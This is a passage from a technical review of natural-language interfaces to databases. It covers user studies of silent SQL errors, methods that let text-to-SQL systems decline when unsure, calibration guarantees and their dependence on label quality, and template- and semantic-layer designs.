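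The study does not measure how often users notice errors. Participants were asked to repair queries that were all wrong, so they had more reason to look for errors than someone who expects a correct answer. A failed repair could also mean that a participant saw the error but did not know how to fix it. Still, even when looking for errors, participants left more than four in ten queries wrong.

The way Ning and colleagues classified queries weakens their comparison of the kinds of help. If a person ignored the explanation, diagram or chatbot and edited the SQL directly, the query was counted under "none". Experienced users ignored the step-by-step explanation for almost half the queries, while novices ignored it for 14%. The "none" group therefore contained a larger share of experienced users' queries than of novices', which could have hidden a benefit for novices. Ning and colleagues broke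 down the use of each tool by skill, but not the repair rates.

### Explanations in steps

The step-by-step explanation came from a tool called DIY. *DIY* describes an exploratory study in which 12 users could inspect a small sample of the data and work out by hand what the answer should be. This lets someone who cannot read SQL check a query, provided that the sample contains a row that exposes the error. If the sample were the two-row TAKES table above, a wrong query would look right.

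*Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes a more recent tool that uses fixed rules to turn each part of the query into one step of an explanation, then has a language model reword the steps to make them easier to read. The tool highlights the words of the question that correspond to each step. For the query that counts registrations, the explanation might read "count all the rows in TAKES", with no step corresponding to the word "students". A careful user could take this as a sign that the program was counting the wrong thing. Because the rules start from the query, the explanation can reveal a mistranslation, as RENDEZVOUS's restatements could, but the rewording can introduce errors.

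Other tools also let the user edit the explanation. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) review several of them in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, including STEPS. A STEPS user who sees a wrong step can correct its wording instead of the SQL. Tian and colleagues tested STEPS with 24 people in 2023. The same research group later built SQLucid, which adds highlighting and compares the question with the query. In a study with 30 people, users completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with the chatbot that Ning and colleagues had also tested. The gap between novices and experts also narrowed.

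This result is more encouraging than the one from Ning and colleagues, perhaps because SQLucid is a better tool. It lets people edit the steps themselves and addresses the main complaint about DIY. The errors may also have been easier to fix. Ning and colleagues thought their own study found no benefit mainly because it used harder errors than earlier studies. Both teams measured completed tasks, which combines noticing an error with repairing it.

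### People who can read SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng ran one of the few recent comparisons between asking in English and writing SQL by hand. Their 20 participants were professionals and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial interface, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that displayed the query it generated and let them edit it. The other ten wrote SQL themselves on the same database system. Both groups had the same 12 tasks from BIRD.

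| Measure | Language model | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 46% | 64% |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

People took 31% less time per query with the language model, but their accuracy was 18 points lower, so the two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour. With only ten people in each group, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). It shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the system repeatedly timed out. Ipeirotis and Zheng graded both groups against BIRD's reference answers, so errors in those answers would have affected both and probably do not explain the gap.

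The result resembles the field study at New York University four decades earlier, in which advisers also did better with SQL. But USL usually rejected a question it could not interpret, whereas the language model nearly always produced a query that ran, partly because the interface hid queries that failed. Most of the wrong answers in the newer study were silent errors. People who wrote their own SQL also got more than a third of the tasks wrong, so silent errors are not limited to language models.

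The participants had advantages over ordinary users because they could read the query and every task came with a hint that named the relevant columns and operations. In recordings from 11 of them, those who used the language model spent their time checking its SQL instead of exploring the schema. Yet more than half of their final answers were wrong. Ipeirotis and Zheng did not record how many wrong queries people noticed and corrected, so we cannot tell from their data what share of the errors the checking caught.

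In both groups, a positive remark during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer. The New York advisers had been fairly realistic about their results with USL, but its failures were easier to see than those in the newer study, where people got a plausible table whether or not the answer was correct.

There is less evidence about people who cannot read SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that people with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with NaLIR, compared with 56 using a search interface with filters. This suggests that English can help them get answers they otherwise could not, but NaLIR asked its users to choose between interpretations. Diagrams may help people who already read SQL. In another study that Ipeirotis and Zheng cite, these readers interpreted queries about 20% faster with diagrams than from the SQL text, and there was weaker evidence that they made fewer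 mistakes. On average, users of SQLucid rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for users of the chatbot. The group with the higher success rate was therefore also more confident, but these averages do not show whether people felt less confident about the answers that were wrong.

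## Systems that decline when unsure, 2022 to 2026

Users miss many silent errors, so researchers have also tried to make the program decline when its answer is likely to be wrong. PRECISE declined when its rules found no valid reading of the question, which is structural abstention. A language model can write a query for almost any question, so it needs a different criterion for declining. In statistical abstention, the program estimates the probability that its answer is right and declines if the estimate is below a threshold.

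### A score that penalises wrong answers

Execution accuracy gives developers no reason to build a system that declines when unsure. In *TrustSQL*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that treats refusals and wrong answers differently. If the database can answer the question, a right query earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong query loses *c* points. If the database cannot answer it, a refusal earns 1 point and any query loses *c*. The penalty *c* is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels out, so a hospital would set it higher than someone looking for patterns in sales data.

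Suppose that two interfaces each receive 100 answerable questions.

| Interface | Right | Wrong | Declined | Execution accuracy | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85% | 85 − 15*c* |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

The cautious interface scores higher when 60 > 85 − 15*c*, or when the penalty *c* is above 25/15 (about 1.67). The early ATIS rule was equivalent to a penalty of 1, so it would have favoured the interface that always answers, with an error score of 30 against 40. With a penalty of 10, that interface would score −65.

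The penalty also determines how sure a program should be before it answers. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. For an answerable question, this beats declining only if *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10.

Lee and colleagues tested 14 methods on four sets of questions. Half the questions in each set were unanswerable, so a program that declined everything would score 50% whatever the penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 10, only two of the 56 results were above 50%, and one of those came from a program that answered one question correctly and declined the rest. Most of the methods used older models, such as GPT-3.5, and newer ones would probably do better.

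One of the failures was a silent error. The question was for the average attendance capacity of all the shows, but the database records only attendance. The program used GPT-4o to check both the question and the finished query, but it still returned the average attendance, 1326.4.

### Signals of confidence

A threshold is useful only if the program's confidence estimate is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Programs commonly estimate confidence by having the model write several queries for the same question and measuring how many agree. The queries can differ because the model generates text partly at random.

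Lee and colleagues used a strict version of this method, in which the program answered only if all five queries agreed. Without this rule, GPT-3.5 got 81.5% of answerable flight questions right and 18.5% wrong. Their scores imply that with the rule it got 34.5% right and about 3% wrong, and declined the rest. The rule removed most of the errors but also more than half of the right answers, so it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as a right answer did good.

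Agreement shows that a model is consistent, but a model can misread a question the same way every time. In the earlier example about how many students are taking courses, it might count registrations instead of students in seven queries out of eight. Comparing the queries' results can miss even the one that differs, because both ways of counting give 2 on the two-row TAKES table, so all eight queries would appear to agree.

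Using token probabilities takes less computation, because it requires only one query. The program can average the probabilities of the query's tokens or take the lowest. But the probabilities can be as high for mistakes as for correct answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, trained a model to choose tables and columns and found that its probabilities were close to 1 for both right and wrong choices.

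A second model can also act as a judge, estimating from the question, the schema and the query whether the query is right. Richardson's *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) compared all these signals on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and the most frequent query was right 45% of the time. The figures below show how often each signal would rank a randomly chosen right query above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50.

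| Signal | Right query ranked higher |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Sampled queries return the same result | 0.61 |
| Token probabilities | 0.67 |
| Sampled queries have the same text | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.78 |
| Both judges combined | 0.82 |

A query that runs is therefore no more likely to be right than one that fails or finds nothing, at least on these questions. The judges did better than the other signals, and combining them helped because they made different mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was overconfident in its own revisions. After one round of checking its work, it reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of its queries, but only 47% of them were right.

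Richardson also trained smaller models as judges. They scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but only about 0.66 on new ones. More varied training data and a larger model did not close the gap. A company could still use a trained judge on its own database if it had enough labelled queries. These results come from a fairly weak query-writing model, and a stronger one may make errors that are harder to detect. When Richardson used a better model to write the queries, a GPT-4o-mini judge's advantage over simple agreement shrank.

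### Reading the model before it writes

All these signals require a finished query. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead assesses the question before the model writes any SQL. As a language model reads the question and the schema, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe, which is a small separate network, uses the activations from a middle layer to estimate the probability that the database can answer the question. If the estimate is too low, the program declines.

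Training a probe on about 300 labelled examples took ten minutes, and the probe added about two milliseconds per question. Measuring agreement among ten samples requires running the model ten times instead of once.

The probe's F1 score averaged 88.5% with one model and 88.8% with another across four test sets, one of which covered reading comprehension rather than databases. F1 combines the share of relevant cases that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A measure based on agreement between samples averaged about 70%, but Ren and colleagues compared the samples' text, which may have put that measure at a disadvantage. The probe did worst on ambiguous questions, scoring about 80%. It also sometimes missed near matches, such as a question about revenue when the database had only gross profit.

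The method requires the model's activations, so it does not work with models available only through a vendor's service. It must also be retrained for each kind of database. The probe estimates whether a question is answerable, so it does not directly protect against a wrong query for an answerable question.

### Eight kinds of unanswerable question

Unanswerable questions are common in practice. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial product by Wang and colleagues, in which 20% of users' questions were ambiguous, outside the database or otherwise problematic. Saxer and colleagues tried simply telling the model when to decline and showing it examples.

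Researchers compiled 80 questions that a database about cancer biomarkers could not answer properly, ten of each of eight kinds. With rules alone, Llama 3.3 recognised 37% of them. With examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions, it recognised nearly 80%. The results varied widely by kind of question.

| Kind of problem | Example | Recognised with both kinds of example |
|---|---|---|
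| Missing column | the 3D structure of a protein | nearly all |
| Missing value | genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues" | 50% |
| Ambiguous comparison | which biomarkers are "more reliable" | 90% |
| Ambiguous column | the "score" for a gene in lung cancer | at most 30% |

The model could detect a missing column from the schema, but the schema did not list the values in each column, so a query about Martian tissue would run and return an empty result. When several columns fitted a question, the model often wrote a query using one of them without accounting for the others.

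Each kind had only ten questions, so 30% is three questions. The examples of unanswerable questions came from the same set of 80, and the program picked those most similar to the question being tested. The figures may therefore be too high for questions of an unanticipated kind.

The instructions did not make the model needlessly cautious. Its accuracy on 99 answerable questions stayed at about 60% when Saxer and colleagues added unanswerable examples to the answerable ones. But it still answered many of these questions wrongly, and recognising unanswerable questions cannot prevent those errors. Saxer and colleagues also sent error messages back to the model so that it could repair failed queries. This removed the database errors but increased the number of wrong results, so some visible failures probably became silent ones.

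### Abstention while choosing tables

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* notes that most agent frameworks assume the system must always produce a query. Chen and colleagues' RTS system can stop before it writes one, during schema linking, the step where the model lists the tables and columns it needs.

Suppose that someone asks the university database for the grades in Algebra. The right tables are COURSES and TAKES. If the model writes COURSES and then begins to write LECTURERS, the first wrong token is a branching point, where the list departs from the correct one. RTS tries to detect such points as follows:

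1. The developers run the model on questions whose correct tables they know, and record its activations at every token.
2. When the model makes a mistake, they note the branching point, replace the wrong token with the right one and let the model continue.
3. They train a small classifier on each layer's activations to recognise branching points.
4. For a new question, RTS combines the five best classifiers. If they indicate a branching point, it declines or asks the user whether the table is relevant.

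More than 90% of the incorrect lists had only one or two branching points, so a user could often repair them by answering one or two questions.

On BIRD, the model without abstention chose exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions. With abstention, it chose tables for 68.1% of questions and was right on 98.9% of those. It declined the other 31.9%, but would have chosen correctly for about two fifths of them, or 12.8% of all questions. Adding a second model to review the refusals cut these needless refusals to 2.2% of all questions, but lowered accuracy on the answered questions to 90.8%.

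When RTS got help instead of declining, it chose the right tables for 96.9% of questions and the right columns for 96.0%, assuming the help was accurate. In a study with 20 students, even those who had never used SQL could usually say whether a table or column was relevant. Their accuracy fell to 89% for columns in difficult questions.

RTS's statistical guarantee covers only the detection of branching points. Even with the tables and columns corrected, the two models Chen and colleagues tested wrote queries matching BIRD's answer for only about 65% of questions. Some mismatches may be due to faults in BIRD, but a program can also find the right tables and still count the wrong rows or leave out a condition.

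### How conformal risk control works

Conformal risk control can set a limit on wrong final answers. It works with any confidence score, and requires a calibration set, a collection of questions for which someone has already labelled the program's answers as right or wrong. To limit wrong answers to 10%, a developer would

1. run the program on the calibration questions and record the confidence score and label for each answer;
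2. consider a range of thresholds, and for each one count the wrong answers, W, that the program would still have given;
3. calculate (W + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions;
4. choose the lowest threshold for which this is at most 10%;
5. have the program answer a new question only if its score reaches that threshold.

If no threshold passes, the program declines everything. Here is an example with 99 calibration questions.

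| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (W + 1)/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 18 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 12 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 8 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 3 | 4% |

If these were the only thresholds, the developer would choose 0.8. The formula adds 1 in case the answer to the new question is also wrong. Because of this addition, a strict limit requires plenty of data. A 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration questions, even if the program gets none of them wrong.

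The method guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most 10%, averaged over the possible calibration sets and new questions. This holds however good or bad the confidence score is, since a poor score only makes the program decline more often.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. The new question is then no more likely to cause an error than any of the others. This condition fails if a company calibrates the program on questions from its analysts and then gives it to the sales staff, or if it adds new tables. The guarantee is also an average, so the program could be wrong much more than 10% of the time on questions about one department.

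Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested whether thresholds set on one dataset still work on another. The tests used tasks other than database querying, such as finding names in text and answering general knowledge questions. When the model's error rate on the second dataset was above the limit, the thresholds missed their target in 14 of 16 cases.

### Wrong among all questions or among answers

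In the example above, the program would answer 60 questions and get eight wrong. That is about 8% of all the questions but 13% of the answers. The procedure limits the error rate across all questions, but a user looking at an answer needs to know the error rate among answers.

The two limits also require different numbers of refusals. Suppose that a program would get 30 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, and that it could detect its errors perfectly. To keep wrong answers to 10% of all questions, it must decline 20 of the 30. It then gives 80 answers, and 12.5% of them are wrong. To keep wrong answers to 10% of the answers it gives, it must decline a share *d* such that

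(0.30 − *d*) / (1 − *d*) ≤ 0.10

Kotte proves that if the error rate before declining is μ and the limit for answered questions is α, any method must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. For an error rate of 30% and a limit of 10%, the minimum is (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 22%.

The difference looks small because the detector in this example is perfect. With a useless detector, a program could meet the first limit by declining two thirds of the questions at random, which would leave wrong answers to 10% of all questions. But 30% of the answers it gave would still be wrong, and it could meet the second limit only by declining every question.

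Real signals are somewhere in between. In Richardson's test, about 55% of the queries were wrong. To keep errors to 30% of answered questions, a perfect detector would have to decline about 36% of all questions. The best signal, which combined the two judges, declined 73%, and 24% of the answers it let through were wrong. Agreement among samples did not achieve a low error rate at any threshold.

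### Guarantees that depend on the labels

Even when the questions do not change, the guarantee covers only what the calibration labels count as wrong. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters for text-to-SQL, using 508 reworded Spider questions and four models specialised in SQL. For each question, a model wrote 50 queries, and the program grouped those that returned the same result. The program answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the 50 queries as its confidence score. Conformal risk control used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold, set to limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions. The researchers measured the errors on the other half and repeated the procedure for 200 random splits.

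The labels usually come from comparing results on the single database supplied with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues compared these labels with the stricter test suite's labels and, for two of the models, with the two SQL experts' verdicts. The experts had to run each query without seeing the reference query or the confidence score, and they agreed on whether an answer was right in 97.9% of cases.

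| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | XiYanSQL, 32B | Kwai-AutoSQL, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set by the developer | 10% | 10% |
| By the labels used for calibration | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| By the test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| By the experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The method worked almost exactly as promised when judged by its own labels, but the experts' judgements showed that it allowed about twice as many wrong answers as promised for one model and 1.7 times as many for the other. Wrong answers were counted as a share of all questions, including those the program declined, so they made up a larger share of the answers a user would see.

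The labels caused the discrepancy. They matched the experts' verdicts on only about 80% of the answers on which the experts agreed. A wrong query could be labeled correct because it happened to return the right result on one database, or because it matched a faulty reference query. The calibration procedure could not detect either problem. Adding calibration questions labeled the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

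Changing the confidence score did not help either. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five other scores, two of them based on token probabilities. For all six scores and all four models, the share of answers judged wrong was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher with the test suite than with the calibration labels.

The test suite was not a safe substitute for the experts because it underestimated one model's errors and overestimated the other's. When the researchers used the suite for both grouping and calibration, wrong answers, as counted by the experts, fell to about 17.6% and 12.6%, still above the limit. Most of this improvement came from declining more questions, since the program usually chose the same query as before.

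Checking only the answers a test rejects can also mislead. An AI reviewer judged most of the answers the suite had rejected to be acceptable. With those corrections alone, the programs appeared to make fewer errors than their own labels indicated. Experts also reviewed answers the suite had accepted, and their verdicts reversed that conclusion.

The choice of database also affected the comparison of confidence scores. A score based on matching results always looked better when the labels came from the same databases used to group the queries. Judged by the suite's labels, grouping on the suite improved the score's ranking of right and wrong answers by 8.3 points for XiYanSQL and 9.2 for Kwai-AutoSQL. Judged by the experts' labels, the improvements were 1.5 points (not statistically significant) and 7.0 points. A developer who relied on the suite's labels could therefore have greatly overestimated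 the benefit for XiYanSQL.

Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes such a guarantee state which labels were used to calibrate it and which to test it, and report the risk under both the single database and the test suite. They advise against treating the difference between the two as real risk until someone has audited the benchmark. An audit can begin with simple checks, such as for reference queries that return nothing or that sort numbers stored as text. If a score is based on matching results, they also recommend testing it against labels from a source that was not used to group the queries.

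The expert figures cover two models, one set of generated queries and one benchmark, and the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis. The gap could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. But a company that calibrates a program by comparing results on one database faces the same problem, and it may have no test suite to compare against. To rely on a 10% limit, it would need people who know the data to judge a sample of answers to its own users' questions, including answers that appear right.

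## Language models in front of fixed queries, 2021 to 2026

A company can have experts write queries in advance instead of having them judge a program's queries afterwards. A language model then only has to work out which prepared query the user wants. *Never the Number* argues for this design in detail. Its author, Allen Wu, led the development of such a system at Apple between 2021 and 2024 for sales staff who could not read SQL and had depended on technical colleagues for their figures.

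### Four roles and one rule

Wu divides the work among four roles.

| Role | Task | May a language model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | records what the user has specified and leaves the rest blank | yes |
| Elicitor | chooses what to ask the user next, and words it | yes |
| Grounder | decides whether the details add up to a question the system can answer | no |
| Compiler | turns that question into a query | no |

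The last column follows from the rule that a component able to fabricate may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns. Wu proposes the same rule for programs that take actions.

A mistake by the interpreter or elicitor makes the user take an extra turn, but a mistake by the grounder or compiler could produce a wrong figure. The grounder must therefore always return either an answerable question or an explicit failure, never an approximation. The compiler must always produce the same query for the same question, so that anyone can later reconstruct the query behind a figure. A confirmation step like the one in RENDEZVOUS separates the interpreter and elicitor from the grounder and compiler.

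The system declines a question when it has no way to express it, so it needs no estimate of its own confidence. Wu calls this structural abstention. PRECISE did it with a lexicon, and Wu's system with a few thousand templates. One of them was, in slightly tidied form,

```
What are the <product family> sales by <store class> in <city>?
```

For each template, someone who knew the data specified which table to use, which columns the slots referred to and how to aggregate the figures.

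### One question answered and two declined

Wu gives an example with an invented city, Riverton:

1. The user types "sales". No template needs only a measure, so the system asks for more details. It chooses what to ask for by predicting which details usually go together, taking the user's earlier questions into account.
2. The user adds phones, premium-tier stores and Riverton. The system now has a measure, a product family, a store class and a city, which fit the template above.
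3. The system asks whether the user means "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?"
4. If the user agrees, ordinary code builds the query and the database runs it. The system then puts the result into a sentence based on the confirmed question.

To find a template, the system uses a row of ones and zeros to record which kinds of detail it has. If the kinds are product, place, measure, date and store, "How many Phone 12 did store A sell yesterday?" becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), because only the place is missing. Each template has a row in the same format. The system stores the actual values, such as "Phone 12", separately.

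Suppose the user asks for sales at premium-tier and standard authorised stores together. A store can belong to both classes. If premium-tier stores sold 300 phones and standard ones sold 400, and both figures include the same 100 phones sold by stores in both classes, adding the figures gives 700, although the stores sold only 600. Wu's system would detect that the request combined two overlapping classes and ask the user to query one at a time. Wu writes that such a request has no correct answer, but 600 is correct if the user wants the total for stores in either class. The refusal is therefore partly due to limits on what the templates could express.

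A question such as why phone sales in Riverton fell can also fall outside all the templates. The system might first ask for more details. If it still couldn't answer, it would suggest the nearest questions it could answer, such as phone sales by store class. PLANES gave its users no such help. Wu's system also drew its autocomplete suggestions and the recommended questions on its home page from the templates, so users could see some of what it covered before asking, as they could with NLMenu.

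The published examples don't always follow the design. In one, a user types "phone sales in Riverton" and the system reports 5,100 sales on a particular day, though the user gave no date. The reply includes the date, but the example shows no confirmation. The system also selected templates partly by how similar their wording was to the question. If it picked a similarly worded template with a different meaning, only the confirmation could reveal the error. Wu acknowledges that users may approve a restatement carelessly, and that a badly written template would be a silent bug.

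### Two years in use, and a replacement

The system took about a year to develop and ran for roughly two. Wu reports that sales teams could answer recurring questions themselves, but gives no figures for accuracy, speed or use. The team also never counted how often the system answered directly, asked for details or suggested other questions. The case study shows that a small team could build such a system and keep it running, but not how many of its users' questions it could answer.

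Wu's central claim is that a visible refusal is better than a wrong answer that looks right. Wu says that nobody has tested this directly, and suggests giving the same questions to both kinds of system and counting how often users notice an error.

The team built two alternatives. One was a language model trained to write SQL, using tens of thousands of questions and queries that the template system had produced. It did well on common questions but gave no sign of which answers were wrong, and the team never deployed it. The other was an agent that used tools to look up dates and store names, wrote a query, ran it and summarised the result. It replaced the template system towards the end of the project.

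Wu argues that the replacement supports the design, because the team chose the alternative that preserved what the templates were meant to protect. The agent left arithmetic to the database and kept a record of its tool calls, so users could partly trace how it reached an answer.

The replacement can also be read as evidence against the design. In Wu's own comparison, the agent fails by giving "fluent wrong" answers, just as the abandoned model did, and the same question can lead to different queries. The agent also breaks Wu's rule, because a model that writes the query can change the value. Leaving arithmetic to the database does not clearly distinguish the agent from the abandoned model either. Wu lists that model's arithmetic as "generated", but it also wrote SQL, which a database would normally execute. The main remaining difference is the record of tool calls, which sales staff who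 could not read SQL may have found hard to use. Once the agent was fast enough, the company may have cared more about broader coverage than about making failures visible. Wu gives no results for the agent, so the case study cannot settle whether the replacement counts against the design.

### What vendors fix and what their models write

Many companies use a semantic layer for a similar purpose. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* describes it as a formal mapping from business terms to tables that also restricts which joins and filters a query may use. A layer might define revenue as online sales excluding cancelled orders.

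*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two forms of semantic layer. In the runtime form, fixed code turns a structured request into SQL and returns an error if the request uses an undefined term. In the context form, the model's prompt includes the definitions, and the model may misapply them.

The dbt Semantic Layer is of the runtime kind. As its makers Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, explain, the model chooses metrics and dimensions, and an engine called MetricFlow writes the SQL. A question about October's revenue by region might become

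```
metric:    revenue
group by:  region
filter:    month = October 2026
```

The engine supplies the joins and the formula. Ganz and Perigaud write that the query is guaranteed to be correct if the model picks the right metric and dimensions. If the user meant profit but the model picked revenue, the engine would return a correctly calculated revenue figure. The guarantee also assumes that the definitions are right.

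Snowflake's product fixes less in advance. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst*, the data team defines formulas and join paths, and supplies sample questions with checked SQL to guide the model. *Building with Snowflake Cortex Analyst*, a user's account, explains that the model writes its own SQL if no checked query matches.

Databricks' Genie also uses approved queries. The company's *Use parameters in SQL queries* gives an example that totals open sales opportunities by region, with a blank for the forecast category. When Genie fills in the blank and uses the query, it marks the answer "Trusted", and users can inspect the SQL and the value Genie filled in. The label means that a person vetted the query and that Genie judged the question to match it. Genie could still choose the wrong approved query or fill in the wrong category, and the answer would carry the same label.

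| Product | What people fix in advance | What the model does | If the approved material does not cover the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbt Semantic Layer | metrics, dimensions and relationships | chooses metrics and dimensions | the engine returns an error |
| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | formulas, join paths and checked queries | writes SQL, guided by these | the model writes SQL without a matching checked query |
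| Databricks Genie | available tables and example queries | fills in an approved query or writes a new one | the answer lacks the "Trusted" label |

Genie can query only the tables that the data team has attached. Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent* states that a question about data the user is not allowed to see produces an empty response. The user could take this to mean that no records match, the kind of false inference that Copestake and Sparck Jones described in 1990.

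### Accuracy with and without a layer

Ganz and Perigaud tested their product on 11 questions about an insurance database, running each question 20 times. With either of two models, the layer scored 72.7% on the original tables and direct SQL generation scored 64.5%. In every run, the layer answered the same eight questions correctly and failed the other three, because those needed more joins than MetricFlow allowed. Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model add three tables designed to make all 11 questions answerable.

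| Model | Method | Original tables | With three added tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | direct SQL | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | semantic layer | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | direct SQL | 64.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | semantic layer | 72.7% | 100.0% |

The added tables improved direct SQL by about 20 to 26 points, more than the remaining gap between the two methods. Ganz and Perigaud also claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data", but their accuracy figures do not separate wrong answers from errors. In a preliminary trial, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered only about 87% of the questions within the layer's scope.

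Eleven questions are too few to rank the best systems. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports 220 correct answers in 220 runs for a rival product that needs no hand-built model of the data.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which also sells a semantic layer, but they tested a plain document of about 9,000 characters in which a data analyst explained a retail database. The database's inventory table has a new row each day for every product in every store. Adding up all the rows gives a stock figure about 1,000 times too high, so the document included an instruction to use only the latest ones. On 99 questions, three models scored between 45.5% and 50.5% without the document and between 67.7% and 68.7% with it. Adding the document helped far more than switching models, but nearly a third of the answers were still wrong.

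*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested definitions with and without enforced rules. Pillai, an architect at Cox Automotive, is independent of the layer vendors but designed the system under test. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the SQL for 100 questions about invented car-dealership data and 40 about real US vehicle-safety records. A security violation is a query that ignores a limit on which records the user may see.

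| What the model received | Correct, invented data | Correct, real data | Security violations, invented data | Security violations, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The schema | 0% | 65% | 78% | 33% |
| Relevant parts of the schema | 0% | 62% | 53% | 25% |
| Approved definitions | 50% | 68% | 35% | 33% |
| Definitions, access rules and automatic checks | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On the real data, definitions alone improved accuracy by only three points. Pillai credits enforcement with preventing the security violations, but only the full system's prompt included the user's access rule. On the invented data, the full system's checks sent back nine of 82 queries for revision, so most of the improvement probably came from telling the model the rules. Pillai also used the same checks to score the systems, which makes the result of zero violations less surprising.

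Pillai then tried harder questions on four models. With the checks, none broke a filter or security rule in three runs. But Llama 3.3 was right only 25% of the time, and in all three runs Opus 4.8 invented a formula for "year-over-year change", a metric that the approved definitions did not include. Automatic checks can enforce a known rule even with a weak model, but they help less when the model has to recognise that a definition is missing.

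In the comparison described in the first section, Ai's system with the approved list was right in all three runs on 37 of 38 questions, compared with 21 for direct SQL. With two other models, it scored 36 and 35. Ai had excluded six questions after seeing the systems' outputs. With those included, the scores are 38 and 22 out of 44, so the advantage does not depend on the exclusions.

A semantic layer can also help a model that writes its own final query. In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026), an agent sent simple structured requests to a fixed compiler, then reused table names, column expressions and joins from the resulting SQL in a more complex query. Any assurance from the compiler covered only those parts, not how the agent combined them. The agent scored 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow, which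 the paper reports as third place. The top score on the public leaderboard at the end of May was 90.3%, so the figures may come from different versions of the leaderboard.

These tests are good evidence that business definitions improve accuracy. None of them compares a fixed compiler with a model writing its own SQL from the same definitions, so they cannot show how much the compiler itself adds.

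### The cost of approved definitions

Someone has to write the definitions, and for the insurance database Ai described 26 relationships and gave a justification for each. Three of them link a policy to its holder, to the agent who sold it and to its underwriter. The database records holders and agents in the same table, so a query that omits the person's role could mix them up.

Wu found that the first few hundred templates provided most of the coverage because a few kinds of question were common. Later templates help fewer people, but an unusual question still fails without a template for it.

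Baidu tried to automate this work. In *CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model creates views, which are stored queries that users can treat as tables. The model produced 84 views for the 11 databases in BIRD's development set in 22.5 minutes. In data from one Baidu business line, the share of queries that needed a join fell from 90.8% to 25.7%, and the accuracy of an existing text-to-SQL method rose from 6.0% to 23.5%. On BIRD, accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 63.4%. Automation saves labour, but if the model puts the wrong join in a view, every query that uses the view repeats the error.

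Definitions also need updating as the business and its questions change. Snowflake's *Verified query suggestions (Preview)* (2025) describes a feature that monitors users' requests and suggests new queries for people to check. Snowflake can also reuse the logic of a checked query. In an example from Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries*, a query that counts last month's active users supplies the definition of "active" for other questions. A mistake in that definition would affect those answers too. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* warns that inaccurate queries can reduce the product's accuracy.

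Automatic checks may not catch a bad definition. Lee checked each query before and after running it, but both checks relied on the same definitions, so an error in a metric could pass both. On development questions, 14 of the 86 answers that passed the checks were wrong, for various reasons.

Even correct definitions can make a system too cautious. In Lee's final test, the system declined 12 of the 40 answerable questions and asked for unnecessary clarification on four. Wu estimates that his system's confirmation step takes a couple of seconds, but even users who already know exactly what they want must go through it.

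Wu considers fixed queries unsuitable for analysts exploring unfamiliar problems. Each answer shapes the analysts' next question, which may have no template, and they can inspect SQL themselves. The design is worthwhile only if users cannot check the query, the same kinds of question recur, and wrong answers do more harm than refusals.

### Sending the remaining questions to a freer model

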